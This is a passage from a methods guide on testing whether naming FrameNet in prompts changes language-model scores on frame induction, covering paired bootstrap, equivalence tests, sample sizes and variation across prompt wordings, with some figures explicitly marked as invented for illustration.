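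The two explanations then predict different scores. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Labels in the demonstrations | "FrameNet" in the prompt? | Score if name and labels only show the form | Score if either can trigger recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 58 | 58 |
| Original | No | 58 | 58 |
| New | Yes | 56 | 56 |
| New | No | 56 | 46 |

In both cases the new labels lower the score by two points even with the name present, perhaps because they fit less well. Only the last row distinguishes between the explanations. If recall matters and the original labels were triggering it, replacing them should make the name useful again. The name might also conflict with labels that aren't FrameNet's, so this comparison should also include the invented name.

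A prompt without demonstrations contains no label names, so the test has three settings: no demonstrations, demonstrations with the original labels, and demonstrations with new labels. Six prompts in each setting give 18 conditions per model, and the description with the name added gives three more.

### Comparing the same items

The tester should run each test item with every version of the prompt, using the same demonstrations in the same order. Comparing the results for each item then removes the variation caused by some items being harder than others.

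Paired results also show changes that cancel out in the total, as happened when He and colleagues reordered their codebook. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two ways of shrinking a model to save memory, using 1,000 school mathematics problems. The accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but 9.12% of answers were right with the first method and wrong with the second, and 8.54% were the other way round. In 128 of 145 public comparisons where a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, the two models got different items right.

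A *paired bootstrap* measures the uncertainty of the difference. It repeatedly resamples the items with replacement, as Golchin and Surdeanu did, keeps each item's results together and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% interval.

For frame induction, the tester should resample whole verbs rather than single sentences, because sentences with the same verb tend to score well or badly together. An average test part in the study by Yano and colleagues has 27,537 sentences but only about 831 verbs, so the interval will be wider than it would be if the sentences were independent. It is safer to cluster the sentences once, keep the precision and recall of each, and recalculate the F-score for each sample of verbs. Clustering every sample afresh would inflate the score, because a sentence drawn twice would normally share a group with its own copy.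 Clustering only once means the interval leaves out variation in the clustering itself, which the tester could estimate by repeating the whole procedure on random subsets of verbs, drawn without repeats.

### Showing that a difference is small

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that when a 95% interval includes zero, there may be no meaningful difference, or the data may be too few or too variable to detect one. It is therefore a mistake to report such a result as "no difference", as researchers often do. A name-removal test with ten items would hardly ever find a significant effect, whatever the model had memorised.

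Showing that a difference is negligible requires an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter, then tests two hypotheses:

- the true difference is m or more
- the true difference is −m or less

If we can reject, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the true difference is −m or lower and the hypothesis that it is m or higher, the true difference probably lies between −m and m. This procedure, called two one-sided tests, gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

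Bisharat and colleagues used an equivalence margin of five points in their renaming study. Claude Opus 4.8's score, graded by behaviour, fell by 3.1 points with renaming (90% interval −0.2 to 6.7). The interval includes zero but extends beyond five, so the result establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. More tasks might have narrowed the interval enough to establish one or the other.

GPT-5's score did not change on average, and the interval for the change, −2.9 to 2.9 points, lies well inside the margin, so the result formally counts as equivalence. But GPT-5 was originally correct on only 10.9% of attempts, so a loss of 2.9 points would be over a quarter of its successes. With a margin of a tenth of the original score, about 1.1 points, the same data would have been inconclusive.

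One control in the study gave a clear answer under only one kind of grading. Bisharat and colleagues also tried meaningful replacement names, to check whether random names were hard because they were meaningless. When graded by name, Opus scored 19.7% with random names and 20.0% with meaningful ones, and the 90% interval for the difference (−2.1 to 1.3) was within the equivalence margin. When graded by behaviour, on fewer tasks, it scored 39.0% and 37.7% respectively, and the interval was too wide to establish equivalence.

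Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest and fixing it in advance. In a name-removal test, the smallest effect of interest depends on the claim the score is supposed to support, so a drop of under one point can be small for one claim but substantial for another. After fine-tuning, Gemma's one-step score was 4.0 points above the best of the older models, and removing the name lowered its score by 0.7. Llama's two-step lead was only 1.3 points, and removing the name lowered its score by 0.5, more than a third of that lead.

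A narrow margin takes many items. Singh gives a formula for the number needed to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of items that are right in one run and wrong in the other. Across 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median d was 0.12. With a margin of two points,

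n = (2.487 × √0.12 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,855

Treating the two runs as separate samples would have raised the requirement to 7,722. Halving the margin quadruples it. A true difference of one point does the same, because it leaves only one point of the margin. Removing a name may change more or fewer answers than compression does, so the tester should estimate d from a small trial first. The formula assumes independent items scored as right or wrong, so it doesn't apply directly to the B-cubed F-score.

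### How much scores vary with wording

A confidence interval calculated across test items applies only to the prompt wordings the tester tried. Removing "FrameNet" also changes the wording, and scores can change a lot even when the rewording is unrelated to any resource.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the format of the answer and how they asked for the answer, but the questions stayed the same. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues scored the open models in two ways, by taking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability and by having a second model judge whether the written answer matched the correct one.

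On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was only half a point, and about one point for an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all twelve templates or wrong under all of them. The rest were correct under some templates and wrong under others, even where overall scores were fairly stable.

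Frame induction is closer to the probability method, because its score depends on the model's internal numbers at a single position instead of a written answer. *GenEOL* (2024), a study of sentence embeddings, cites earlier evidence of a similar problem in its own field, where the results of methods without training vary greatly with the prompt. Llama's 19.6-point fall is smaller than one standard deviation of Gemma 2's scores under the probability method. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't show that the particular wording caused the fall, but Yano and colleagues report only one template with the name and one without it.

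The amount of variation also depends on the task. When Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text to classify, five small models lost between 6.1 and 47.1 points on news topics and film-review sentiment. On two reasoning benchmarks, the change was at most 6.3 points in either direction. They suggest, but did not test, that the models could no longer tell whether to classify a short text or continue it. An untrained Llama may have had similar difficulty with a prompt that didn't name FrameNet.

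Some rewordings lower accuracy too much to serve as a baseline. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found that replacing words with synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, compared with 1.64 points for changes in sentence structure. Their example of synonym replacement changes the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This removes the established name of the theory the question is about, so part of the larger fall may come from removing names.

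*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which equivalent prompts must keep the task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same. Removing "FrameNet" may not meet this standard, because the model may then infer a different answer format.

The measure of variation matters too. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded each problem about 20 times on average. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original school mathematics problems, but solved every version of only 38.2% of them. Adding more versions can lower that second figure but never raise it, so it doesn't show how far an average score would move.

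The solution is to write several templates and run each with and without the name. One alternative template for FrameNet would be *In "[sentence]", the verb "[verb]" evokes the FrameNet frame*. If three templates scored 61, 54 and 58 with the name and 60, 53 and 57 without it (invented figures), the templates would differ by up to seven points, but the name would add one point to each. A one-point effect from a single template would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in wording, but it would be convincing if it held across many templates. The confidence interval should then come from resampling templates as well as items.

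Each prompt also needs to be run a second time with identical wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that 0.2% to 4.9% of answers changed between correct and incorrect on such reruns, even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word.

### What each pattern of results would mean

In the published Llama scores, the effect of the name disappears when the demonstrations have original labels. Without results for new labels, the scores fit two of the patterns in this table, and the two have very different implications.

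| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The neutral word raises the score as much as "FrameNet" | The effect comes from the wording, not from the name's meaning | Recall through other cues |
| The description raises the score as much as "FrameNet", and adding the name to it changes nothing | The name mainly indicated the form of the answer | Recall through other cues, including the description |
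| "FrameNet" beats every control and still helps when added to the description | The name provides information specific to FrameNet | Whether the model stored test items, labels or general conventions |
| The invented name works as well as "FrameNet" | The gain doesn't require the real name | Whether the invented name resembles "FrameNet" enough to trigger recall |
| PropBank's name works as well as "FrameNet", with similar groups | The name acts as a general cue for linguistic annotation | Knowledge shared by both resources |
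| The name has no effect with demonstrations, whether their labels are original or new | Demonstrations replace what the name contributed, probably the form of the answer | Recall triggered by the test sentences |
| The name has no effect with original labels but helps with new ones | Original labels and the name can provide the same FrameNet knowledge | How much that knowledge adds when both are present |
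| Removing the name raises the score | The name was misleading the model or triggering unhelpful recall | Which of these happened |
| The 90% interval lies within a justified margin across several templates | The name makes no difference that matters in that setting | Recall that doesn't depend on the name |
| The 95% interval includes zero, but the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | Nothing yet | Both a meaningful effect and a negligible one |
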